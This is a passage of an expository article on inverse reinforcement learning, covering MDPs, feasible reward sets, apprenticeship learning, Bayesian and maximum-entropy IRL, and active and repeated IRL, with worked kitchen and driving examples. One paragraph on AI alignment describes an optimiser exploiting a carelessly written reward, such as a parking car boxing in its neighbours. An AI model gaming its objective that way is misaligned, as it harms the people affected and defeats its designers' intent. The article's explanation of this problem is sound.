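# Inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour: online and offline inverse reinforcement learning

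## What inverse reinforcement learning is, and what "online" can mean

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. The solution is a reward function, which scores each state of the world, or each action in a state, with a number for how good it is for the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem for machine learning in 1998. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace earlier related problems to control theory in the 1960s and to economics, where researchers have estimated people's preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s.

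The demonstrator, which many papers call the "expert", is the agent being observed, and the learner is the system that infers its reward function. In offline IRL, the learner works from a fixed record of the demonstrator's behaviour. Papers use "online IRL" for quite different arrangements, in which the record is still growing or the learner itself acts.

### States, actions and values

For example, a household robot might work in a kitchen with two states, dirty floor and clean floor. At each step the robot can sweep or wait. Sweeping a dirty floor cleans it with probability 0.75, and waiting leaves it dirty. A clean floor stays clean whatever the robot does. The dynamics are the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward r(s, a) is 1 if the step begins with a clean floor and 0 otherwise, minus 1 if the robot sweeps. The discount factor γ is 0.8, so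 a reward one step away counts for 80 per cent of the same reward now.

A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formal setting for reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward and a discount (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a policy is the discounted total of reward that an agent can expect from state s onward. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy from then on. For the best policy the two obey a pair of equations named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, with the sum running over all possible next states s′:

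Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

In the kitchen example, the best action on a clean floor is to wait and collect 1 at every step, so V(clean) = 1 + 0.8 × V(clean), which gives V(clean) = 5. On a dirty floor, Q(dirty, sweep) = −1 + 0.8 × (0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × V(dirty)). If sweeping is the best action there, V(dirty) = Q(dirty, sweep), which gives V(dirty) = 2.5. Waiting for one step and then sweeping is worth 0 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0, so sweeping right away is better even though its immediate reward is lower.

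The ordinary problem is to find the policy given the reward. For larger problems with known dynamics, a computer can start from arbitrary values and apply the equations repeatedly until the values converge. If the dynamics are unknown, the agent can learn by trial and error.

### Running the problem backwards

In the inverse problem, the reward is unknown and must be inferred from behaviour. Suppose the robot now watches a person with the same broom. It knows the dynamics but not g, the reward the person gains from each step with a clean floor, or c, the reward they lose for each step of sweeping. The equations above imply that sweeping a dirty floor is optimal whenever c is no more than 3g. Seeing the person sweep therefore rules out some rewards but leaves many others, which theorists call the feasible reward set. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) point out in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning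 Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* that this set includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

Real people do not pick the best action every time. Much of the literature therefore assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator, who chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

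The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the demonstrator, and the number β sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses better actions. With two actions, only the gap between their Q-values matters. In the kitchen that gap is 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5, so the chance of sweeping a dirty floor is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5β)). This is 50 per cent at β = 0, 62 per cent at β = 1, 73 per cent at β = 2 and more than 99 per cent at β = 10.

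The rule makes the inverse problem easier in one respect, because mistakes carry information. If the person sweeps on 73 of 100 steps with a dirty floor, and the learner takes β to be 2, the odds imply a gap of 0.5 between the Q-values, and hence 3g − c = 2. A person who always acted optimally would have revealed only which action was better. To separate g from c, the learner must also see what the person does when the floor is clean. Both actions then leave it clean, so the gap is c, and a person with c = 1 sweeps needlessly on about 12 per cent of steps. A learner that observes this frequency can conclude that c and g are both 1. These values depend on the assumed β. If the learner had taken β to be 1, the same frequencies would have given rewards twice as large.

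Economists and computer scientists derived the formula in different ways, which Rawat and Rust compare. In the economic version, the person always takes the best action, but each action carries a small extra benefit or penalty that only the person can see. If these extra terms follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, an outside observer sees actions chosen with exactly the probabilities above. In the machine-learning version, the agent receives a bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping its policy random. Both versions predict the same choices, but Rawat and Rust doubt that people care how random their own policies are.

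Predictions do depend on whether a method allows for noise in future choices as well as the present one. Both derivations do this by replacing the maximum in the second Bellman equation with a smoothed version, (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a)). Other methods put the ordinary Q-values into the formula, as the kitchen calculation did. With the smoothed values and β = 2, the chance of sweeping the dirty floor falls from 73 to 69 per cent.

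### Copying behaviour and inferring a reward

A robot that only has to copy what the person did may not need a reward function. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy directly to recorded pairs of states and actions. Unlike IRL, it requires no theory of what the demonstrator wants and no assumption that the demonstrator chooses well. Most IRL algorithms also have to solve the ordinary reinforcement learning problem again for each candidate reward they try.

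The extra work is useful when circumstances change. Suppose the broom wears out and a stroke now cleans the floor with probability 0.2. Sweeping is then worthwhile only if c is at most 0.8g, so the person with g = c = 1 would stop. A robot that had copied the rule "if the floor is dirty, sweep" would keep sweeping, while one that had inferred the reward could solve the problem again and stop. Transfer means using a reward inferred under one set of dynamics to choose actions under another, and it works only to the extent that the inferred reward is correct.

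Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. If the robot only copies the expert's actions, it learns to turn right at a certain junction but not what to do at junctions the expert never visited. Small errors make this worse, because each one can take the robot further from the situations in its data. If it instead learns a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route anywhere on the map. Rawat and Rust describe the same idea in Google Maps, where a team fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Their economic example is Denmark's tax on new cars, which had been high for so long that past behaviour gave little direct evidence of how people would respond to a lower tax. Economists therefore estimated what car owners value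 and used that to compute their response.

The difficulty of writing down rewards also interests researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want. Some goals, such as scrambling an egg well, are hard to express as a formula, and an optimiser given a careless formula may exploit it in ways its designer didn't intend. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) give the example of parallel parking in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A car rewarded for parking may park successfully but box in its neighbours, because the reward omits the courtesy that people bring to every driving task. People rarely spell out such standards, but they act on them, so their behaviour is evidence about the objective that the designer failed to write.

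### Five settings

How much a learner can infer from that evidence depends on its access to the demonstrator and the environment. The literature contains at least five arrangements of this access. Authors call the first offline and have used "online" for versions of all the others.

| Setting | Who decides which states the learner sees | Do the learner's actions change the evidence? | Does its conduct count while it learns? |
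|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | The demonstrator, or whoever collected the data | No | No |
| Record that arrives piece by piece | The demonstrator | No | Sometimes, through how well its running estimate fits new observations |
| Learner that explores the environment | The learner, as regards the dynamics; in some versions also as regards the demonstrator's choices | Yes | No, only the final estimate counts |
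| Learner that chooses the task or dynamics | The learner sets the scene, and the demonstrator acts in it | Yes | No, only the final estimate counts |
| Learner that acts beside the demonstrator | Both, through what they do | Yes, and the demonstrator may respond | Yes, under the unknown reward |

With a **fixed dataset**, the kitchen robot has only a month of video. In the version that Zhao and colleagues study, the recorded actions are the demonstrator's, but the states may come from another policy. If the video never shows a clean floor, the robot cannot distinguish g from c, however much computation it uses.

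"Online" can mean that the record of behaviour arrives piece by piece. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) treats learning as a series of sessions, each of which revises the previous estimate of the reward using the behaviour observed since. Its test case is a simulated robot that watches patrols from a fixed spot, with part of the route hidden, and must slip past them before time runs out. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (Li and Burdick, 2017) updates the estimate after every action and suggests home cleaning robots as an application. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) also revises the estimate while a demonstration is still under way, and bounds the loss that builds up in the meantime.

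In these cases the learner gains speed, and the demonstrator behaves as it would if nobody were watching. Arora and colleagues found that their incremental method learned about as well as one that processed everything at once, but took much less time and so missed far fewer deadlines.

So far the robot has known how well the broom works, but often a learner does not know the dynamics and has to try actions to learn them. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner explores an unknown environment and asks for the demonstrator's policy in the states it reaches. It chooses where to go based on its uncertainty about the environment and the policy. In the online setting of Zhao and colleagues, the learner can also explore the environment and ask for the demonstrator's policy.

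Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, also call their setting online, but they use the word only for how the learner estimates the dynamics. Their demonstrations are a fixed batch, which they defend as realistic because most applications start from demonstrations already collected. In the kitchen example, the robot could practise with the broom until it knew the figure of 0.75, but it would learn what the person does on a clean floor only if the video happened to show it. Under the rules of Zhao and colleagues, the robot could go to a clean floor and ask what the person would do there.

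Papers on exploration also differ in how freely the learner may sample. With a generative model, it can sample the outcome of any action in any state, as in a simulator. With a forward model, it must start in a state set by the environment and reach any other state by acting, which is closer to a physical robot's situation.

**Learner that chooses the task.** The robot could instead hand the person a series of brooms, each worse than the last. For a broom that works with probability p, sweeping is worthwhile as long as c is at most 4pg, so the broom at which an optimal person gives up reveals the ratio of cost to gain. If they give up just below p = 0.25, the cost of a step of sweeping equals the value of a clean step. Amin and colleagues formalise this kind of experiment. The person's own reward stays the same across tasks, each task adds a known reward, and the learner chooses the added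 rewards and the environment to narrow down the person's own reward. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns a learner with less control, which selects the trajectories the demonstrator should perform but doesn't change the environment.

**A learner that acts beside the demonstrator.** In every arrangement so far, the learner faced no penalty for a wasted action or an odd request. In a second protocol from Amin and colleagues, tasks arrive from outside, and the learner proposes a policy for each one. If the policy falls short of optimal by more than a set tolerance under the person's true reward, the person counts a mistake and demonstrates the right behaviour. The learner aims to make few mistakes in total, and it receives a demonstration only when it makes one.

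Assistance games go further by putting the person and the machine in the same environment at the same time, both working for a reward that only the person knows. A robot that sweeps the kitchen as soon as the floor is dirty may be serving the household well, but it will never find out whether the person would have chosen to sweep it.

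## 1998 to 2008: inferring a reward from a fixed set of demonstrations

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a control law, the rule by which a controller such as an autopilot responds to the state of a machine. He looked for every performance index, the control engineer's counterpart of a reward function, under which that law would be optimal. He solved the problem for machines with linear dynamics, one control input and a quadratic cost. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) later showed that whether a law counts as optimal depends on which costs are allowed. If the cost can include a product of state and control, every linear feedback law is optimal for some cost, so optimality does not distinguish one such law from another.

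Economists approached the problem through statistics. The inner loop of John Rust's 1987 nested fixed-point algorithm takes a candidate reward function, solves the decision problem and computes the probability of each choice. The outer loop adjusts the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that such records, however many, cannot distinguish people who respond to Gumbel-distributed private shocks, as in Rust's kind of model, from people who randomise for an entropy bonus.

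In the three-page abstract *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, Russell (1998) stated the machine-learning version of the problem. The learner receives measurements of an agent's behaviour in various circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment.

### A test for candidate rewards

Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, supplied the first algorithms. They began with the easiest case, in which the learner knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's whole policy, and the reward R(s) depends only on the state. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities when the demonstrator acts as usual, and Pₐ the table for some alternative action in each state. The value of the demonstrator's policy satisfies V = R + γP₁V, and solving for V gives

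V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no alternative leads to better next states on average, that is, when P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. The immediate reward R(s) is the same for all actions, so it cancels. Substituting for V gives the condition that a reward must satisfy:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every alternative a

Ng and Russell showed that a candidate reward can be checked against observed behaviour using a set of linear inequalities. The rewards that satisfy all of them make up the feasible reward set. Before this result, the obvious way to check a candidate was to solve the whole decision problem under it and compare the solution with the observed behaviour.

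In the kitchen example, a reward that depends only on the state cannot include the effort of sweeping. Suppose a person always sweeps a dirty floor and leaves a clean one alone. Then V(clean) = 5R(clean) and V(dirty) = 1.25R(dirty) + 3.75R(clean), so the gap between them is 1.25 × (R(clean) − R(dirty)). Sweeping moves 0.75 of the probability from the dirty state to the clean one, so the inequality becomes 0.9375 × (R(clean) − R(dirty)) ≥ 0. The learner can infer only that the person likes a clean floor at least as much as a dirty one.

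The all-zero reward passes this test, and so does any other constant. Requiring a strict inequality would exclude the constants, but it would still admit a reward of 0.001 for a clean floor and zero for a dirty one. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the survivors, which Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in full. The learner maximises

Σ minₐ [(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R](s) − λ Σ |R(s)|

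with both sums running over states, subject to the inequality above and a cap on the size of each reward. The first term is the margin by which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best one. The second penalises large rewards, with λ setting the strength of the penalty, so that the learner prefers a simple explanation with few non-zero rewards. A computer can solve this efficiently as a linear program, the maximisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints.

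With a cap of 1, the program for the kitchen gives R(clean) = 1 and R(dirty) = −1 when λ is below 0.9375, and gives zero for both when λ is above it. Ng and Russell recommend a λ just below such a switching point. The cap sets the size of both rewards, and the data support only their order. The program picks one reward, but the others that fit the data remain just as plausible. Theorists did not characterise this ambiguity exactly until the 2020s.

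Ng and Russell also considered the more realistic case in which the learner has only sample trajectories. Their learner keeps a list of policies and searches for a reward under which the demonstrator does better than all of them. It then computes the best policy for that reward, adds it to the list and repeats until the reward looks satisfactory.

### Matching the demonstrator without finding the reward

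Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this loop into an algorithm with a guarantee by giving up on recovering the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. In driving, the features φ might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something.

The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average:

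μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is w·μ(π). The learner estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over the recorded trajectories. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with a vector length of at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
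3. Stop if t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise solve the ordinary reinforcement learning problem for those weights, add the resulting policy to the list and return to step 2.

When the loop stops, no permitted weights exist under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by more than ε. A designer can inspect the policies and pick one. Alternatively, the learner can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's. If the true weights are w* and the mixture's feature expectations are μ̃, then

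|w*·μ̃ − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ̃ − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The bound holds for any w* of length at most 1, so the learner doesn't need to know the true weights. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008) showed how to convert such a mixture into a single policy that earns the same reward.

Abbeel and Ng also bounded the number of demonstrations needed. To come within ε of the demonstrator's performance with probability 1 − δ, 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) trajectories are enough, where k is the number of features. The formula doesn't include the number of states, so a learner can still need few demonstrations in a large world with few relevant features. The bound is loose, however. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 16,384 squares with 64 features and γ = 0.99. With those values, the formula gives about 100,000 trajectories to guarantee an error below 10 per cent of the largest conceivable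 return, with 95 per cent confidence. In the experiment, a few trajectories brought the learner close to the demonstrator, far fewer than methods that copied actions required.

Their better-known experiment used a simulated motorway on which the learner's car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" driver avoided collisions and preferred the right-hand lane, while the "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. After 30 passes through the loop, the researchers inspected the policies and chose one for each style, and these reproduced all five styles. For the nasty driver, the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 under the learned policy. Since nobody had written down a true reward, the researchers could judge success only by watching the car and comparing features.

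The learned weights are a less reliable guide to what the driver wanted. In one driving style, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The algorithm gave the middle lane a weight of 0.81, the left lane −0.28, the right lane −0.51, and driving off the road about −0.01 on either side. The demonstrator never left the middle lane, so the recording contained no evidence that the other lanes were worse than driving off the road. Going by these lane weights alone, a car should leave the road if the middle lane is closed. Abbeel and Ng state that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. The example shows why matching a demonstrator's performance is a weaker result than learning a reward that works in new situations.

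### A probability for every reward

Abbeel and Ng's method returns policies but gives no measure of how uncertain the learner should be about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated that uncertainty as the output. Their learner starts with a prior probability P(R) for each reward function and revises it in the light of the demonstrator's actions. They assumed a soft-optimal demonstrator who chooses by the ordinary Q-values, written Q*, with α in the role of β. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the probability of each reward after n observed choices:

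P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π exp(αQ*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) / Zᵢ(R)

The product runs over the observed choices, and Zᵢ(R) adds up the exponentials for all actions available in state sᵢ.

Suppose the kitchen robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses about the person's reward function. Both assign −1 to sweeping, but only the first assigns 1 to each step with a clean floor. With α = 2, the chance of sweeping a dirty floor is 73 per cent under the first hypothesis and 12 per cent under the second. One sweep raises the probability that the person cares about the floor from 50 to 86 per cent. If the person then waits the next time the floor is dirty, that probability falls to 65 per cent. In Ng and Russell's framework, a demonstrator who did both would have to be exactly indifferent between sweeping and waiting.

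The prior can also encode knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked at zero, when most states probably have negligible reward. They prove that with this prior and a fully known optimal policy, the most probable reward is the one that Ng and Russell's program selects, so the program's penalty on large rewards is equivalent to a Laplace prior. Because a posterior can have several peaks, Ramachandran and Amir recommend using its mean reward rather than its most probable one. They also prove that acting optimally for the mean reward minimises the learner's expected loss.

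The mean has no simple formula, so they estimate it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, which takes a random walk through the space of rewards and visits probable ones more often. After each small step, it updates the best policy for the previous reward instead of solving the problem from scratch. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, its estimates were closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's method. The comparison favoured the Bayesian method because the simulated demonstrators were deliberately imperfect, and the older method assumes an optimal demonstrator. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a sampler that needs less computation per step, scales better than PolicyWalk and also handles continuous state spaces.

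### Maximum entropy

Feature matching had left another ambiguity, because very different behaviour can produce the same feature expectations. For example, a person might sweep a dirty floor with probability 0.2 at each step. If the only feature is whether the floor is clean, this person's discounted total from a dirty start is 1.875. A robot that tosses a coin once, and then either always sweeps or never does, has the same total.

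Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a principle for choosing. Among all probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's features, the learner takes the one with the highest entropy, which favours no path more than the matching requires. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution is

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

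where ζ is a path, f_ζ is the total of each feature along it, θ holds the reward weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f_ζ) over all paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely.

The learner chooses θ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. If f̃ is the average feature count per demonstration, the average log-probability is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

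Differentiating log Z(θ) gives Σ f_ζ exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ), which is the average feature count that the model itself predicts. The gradient is therefore the observed count minus the expected count:

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ

If drivers use less local road than the model predicts, the learner lowers the weight on local road. At the optimum, the predicted and observed counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee also applies.

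Suppose a driver has three routes to the station and the learner has recorded ten trips. The routes differ only in miles of local road and number of turns.

| Route | Local miles | Turns | Trips | Probability at the start | After one update | At the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 5 | 33.3% | 45.8% | 50% |
| B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 33.3% | 30.7% | 40% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 33.3% | 23.5% | 10% |

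The driver averaged 1.0 local miles and 1.2 turns per trip. With both weights at zero, the model predicts 1.33 of each, so the gradient is −0.33 for local miles and −0.13 for turns. A step of size 1 makes these the new weights. Route A then scores −0.27, route B −0.67 and route C −0.93, which gives the probabilities in the sixth column. Repeated updates bring the weights to about −0.80 and −0.69, so this driver treats a mile of local road as slightly worse than a turn.

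A city has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination to find the total weight of all paths through each junction, which gives the probability of each turn. They then work forwards from the start to find how often the model visits each road. When outcomes are certain, L(θ) has no false peaks where gradient steps could get stuck. Ziebart and colleagues point out that methods based on ordinary Q-values, such as Bayesian IRL, lack this property.

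Those methods also treat routes differently. Take three equally good routes, two of which share their first street. A model that applies the exponential rule to ordinary Q-values splits drivers evenly at the first junction and then splits those on the shared street again, so the routes receive 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. Smoothed Q-values do the same, because a street's smoothed value is higher when it has two good continuations instead of one. Oddly, though, the maximum entropy model predicts more traffic along a route if a mapmaker divides it into two nearly identical variants.

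Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS data they collected from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The data covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks, on a road network with over 300,000 segments. Each segment had features for road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. After removing short, circular or noisy trips, they trained the models on 20 per cent of the remaining trips and tested them on 7,403 others. Each model received a trip's start and destination and predicted its route.

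| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90 per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Choices based on ordinary Q-values | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Cheapest route under those Q-value weights | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning, a 2006 method, looks for costs that make the demonstrated route clearly better than any other, and it works poorly when drivers are inconsistent. Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning preferences by any method. Maximum entropy matched about one percentage point more of the distance driven than the best rival. Its advantage was larger in assigning probabilities. It gave the drivers' actual routes nearly three times the probability, on a geometric average, that the Q-value model did. The researchers also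 used these probabilities to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip.

The road network was deterministic, so the experiment didn't test the model where actions have uncertain outcomes. For such cases, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. It weights an action by the average of the exponentiated rewards that may follow, which overstates the appeal of gambles. If an agent must choose between a sure reward of 2 and an even chance of 4 or nothing, the formula predicts that it will gamble 79 per cent of the time, although both options are worth 2 on average. The successor method, maximum causal entropy IRL, removes this bias by letting each choice depend only on what the agent knows when making it. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe this method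 as the most popular formulation of IRL.

### A fixed record, but known dynamics

All these methods learned from a fixed batch of demonstrations and could not question the demonstrator, but they were not offline by today's strict standard. Kang defines the offline problem as one in which the learner has a file of the demonstrator's states, actions and next states, and no other access to the environment. Ng and Russell's inequality requires transition probabilities for actions the demonstrator never takes. Ramachandran and Amir take the dynamics as given, and Ziebart and colleagues use a road map. Abbeel and Ng solve a new reinforcement learning problem in every iteration of their algorithm, and they state that they don't use the demonstrations to learn the dynamics. Their driving learner could use a simulator to work out what happens when a car leaves the road.

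Econometricians had often estimated the dynamics from the same records that contained the choices, which Kang lists as a limitation of their methods. The dynamics are hardest to estimate for actions that the demonstrator avoids. To infer anything from a person's decision to sweep, the robot must know what would have happened if the person had waited, and a video of someone who always sweeps never shows that.

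## 2009 to 2018: the first online methods

A learner with a fixed record of behaviour cannot get evidence that the record leaves out. From 2009, some researchers let the learner ask the demonstrator questions or set up experiments, which can produce evidence that no amount of watching would supply. Others had the learner only watch and revise its estimate after each new action. This does not provide the missing evidence, but it can make an estimate available in time to use it.

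### Asking about the most uncertain state

In the methods of the previous decade, the states in the data depended on the demonstrator or on chance. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner pick a state and ask what the demonstrator would do there. They aimed to match the accuracy of earlier methods with fewer samples.

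Their learner starts from a few demonstrations and a Bayesian posterior over rewards. Each possible reward implies a policy, so the posterior also says how likely it is that the demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability 0.1, 0.5 or any other value. Call this distribution μ(s, a). The learner approximates it by drawing many rewards from the posterior, and then scores each state:

H(s) = (1/|A|) Σ entropy of μ(s, a)

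The sum runs over the |A| available actions. The score is high where the sampled rewards predict different actions by the demonstrator. The learner queries the demonstrator about the highest-scoring state, adds the answer to its data and recomputes the scores.

Suppose the kitchen robot has watched only dirty floors and has two equally likely hypotheses. In the first, a clean step adds 1 to the reward and sweeping subtracts 1. In the second, a clean step adds 0.7 and sweeping subtracts 0.1. With β = 2, both predict that the person sweeps a dirty floor 73 per cent of the time, so another question about dirty floors would not help the robot distinguish them. On a clean floor, the first predicts sweeping 12 per cent of the time and the second 45 per cent, so the robot asks about the clean floor.

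This learner plans only one query ahead, and its score measures uncertainty about the policy, not the reward. Once it can predict the demonstrator's action in every state, the score gives no basis for further queries, even if several rewards still fit. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) proposed another algorithm for choosing queries.

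### Changing the demonstrator's environment

Ng and Russell had shown that many reward functions are consistent with even a complete policy, and most later work treated this ambiguity as a permanent feature of the problem. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) divided the ambiguity into two kinds and argued that much of it comes from watching the demonstrator in a single environment.

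Representational ambiguity concerns the scale and offset of the reward function. If the reward depends only on the state, multiplying it by a positive number or adding the same constant to every state's reward never changes optimal behaviour. For four states, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) describe the same preferences, so the learner can fix the lowest reward at 0 and the highest at 1 without losing information. The constant reward is an exception. An agent that is indifferent to everything may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with real preferences, so Amin and Singh do not require the learner to recognise a constant reward.

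Experimental ambiguity remains when two substantively different rewards explain the same observations. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y a little and pass through it when doing so doesn't lengthen the route. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is far away and y is close, the agent's new route can reveal which reward it has.

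They first consider an experimenter who can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of d states and see the agent's optimal policy each time. The procedure has two stages:

1. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose, within each pair, which one to occupy forever. The preferred states go through to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until one is left. A similar tournament finds the worst state.
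2. In every other state, the agent can either stay forever or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The agent stays if the state's reward is at least 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α by binary search, halving the range of possible rewards each time.

If a state's true reward is 0.6, the agent stays at α = 0.5, where the gamble is worth 0.5, so the reward is at least 0.5. At α = 0.25 the gamble is worth 0.75 and the agent takes it, so the reward is at most 0.75. One experiment can contain a separate gamble for every state, so the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough, with seven for each of the two tournaments and six for the gambles.

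The result overturned the view that the inverse problem is inherently ill-posed, but it assumes the agent never makes a mistake. A single mistake sends the binary search into the wrong half of the range, and the procedure has no step for correcting this.

Few experimenters can design any environment they like, so Amin and Singh also studied the case where the experimenter must choose from a limited set. The experimenter tracks all the reward functions consistent with the observations so far. For each available environment, it works out the least informative response that any of those functions could produce. It then picks the environment where that response would rule out the largest volume of reward functions. This greedy rule needs at most n × ln(V/ε) experiments to do nearly as well as the best strategy is guaranteed to do with n, where V is the starting volume. When there are many unknowns,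 however, a large cut in volume can leave each reward nearly as uncertain as before. For example, narrowing the range of each of 100 rewards by 5 per cent removes more than 99 per cent of the volume.

Amin and Singh measured the error in the inferred reward directly. Their agent lived in a 10 × 10 grid in which one square was worth 10, five squares were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The experimenter could only add or remove walls. They tried Ng and Russell's selection rule on 100 random single mazes with various settings, and even the best combination of maze and settings left an error above 5 on the worst-estimated square. With 25 mazes chosen by an approximate version of the greedy rule, the error fell to 0.27. With 25 mazes drawn at random, the better of two sampling methods left an error of 0.97, a level the greedy rule reached after 16 mazes. Most of the improvement came from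 seeing the agent in several environments, and choosing those environments with the greedy rule reduced the remaining error by more than two thirds.

### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

Amin and colleagues turned this idea into a model of a machine that works for one person across many tasks. The person's fixed, unknown reward θ\* stands for whatever the person brings to every activity, such as staying healthy, keeping solvent and not breaking the law. If R is the known reward that a task adds, the right behaviour is whatever maximises

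Y = θ\* + R

The known task reward R removes the ambiguity in the scale of θ\* that remained in the 2016 paper. Doubling θ\* while R stays the same changes their relative weight, which changes the optimal behaviour in some task. Amin and colleagues prove that two candidates for θ\* produce the same optimal behaviour in all tasks only if they differ by the same amount in every state. They remove this remaining ambiguity by setting the reward of one reference state to 0, and assume all the other rewards lie between −1 and 1.

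**When the learner picks the tasks.** The learner uses the same environment throughout. In each state, the person can stay forever or move to the reference state, which is worth nothing. Staying is optimal when θ\*(s) + R(s) is at least 0, so the learner can find θ\*(s) by varying R(s) and observing whether the person stays.

Suppose the state is "parked so as to box in a neighbour" and its true value to the person is −0.3.

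| Task reward for the state | What the person does | What the learner concludes about θ\*(s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves | Between −1 and 0 |
| 0.5 | Stays | Between −0.5 and 0 |
| 0.25 | Leaves | Between −0.5 and −0.25 |
| 0.375 | Stays | Between −0.375 and −0.25 |

After seven tasks, the midpoint of the range is within 0.01 of the true value. The learner can vary the task rewards of all states at once, so seven tasks are enough for any number of states. A learner that knows θ\* this precisely can compute near-optimal behaviour for any new task without further demonstrations.

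A working machine has to take the tasks it is given, so the second protocol allows an adversary to choose them. The person corrects the learner with a demonstration whenever its proposed policy is more than ε worse than optimal. The learner may never find θ\*. If every task is the same, for instance, it can keep copying the first demonstration without learning anything more. Since it also makes no further mistakes in that case, Amin and colleagues bound the number of mistakes instead of the error in the reward.

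Let x be the vector of the shares of discounted time that a policy spends in each state. The value of the policy is (θ\* + R)·x, which is linear in the unknown reward. The learner then works as follows:

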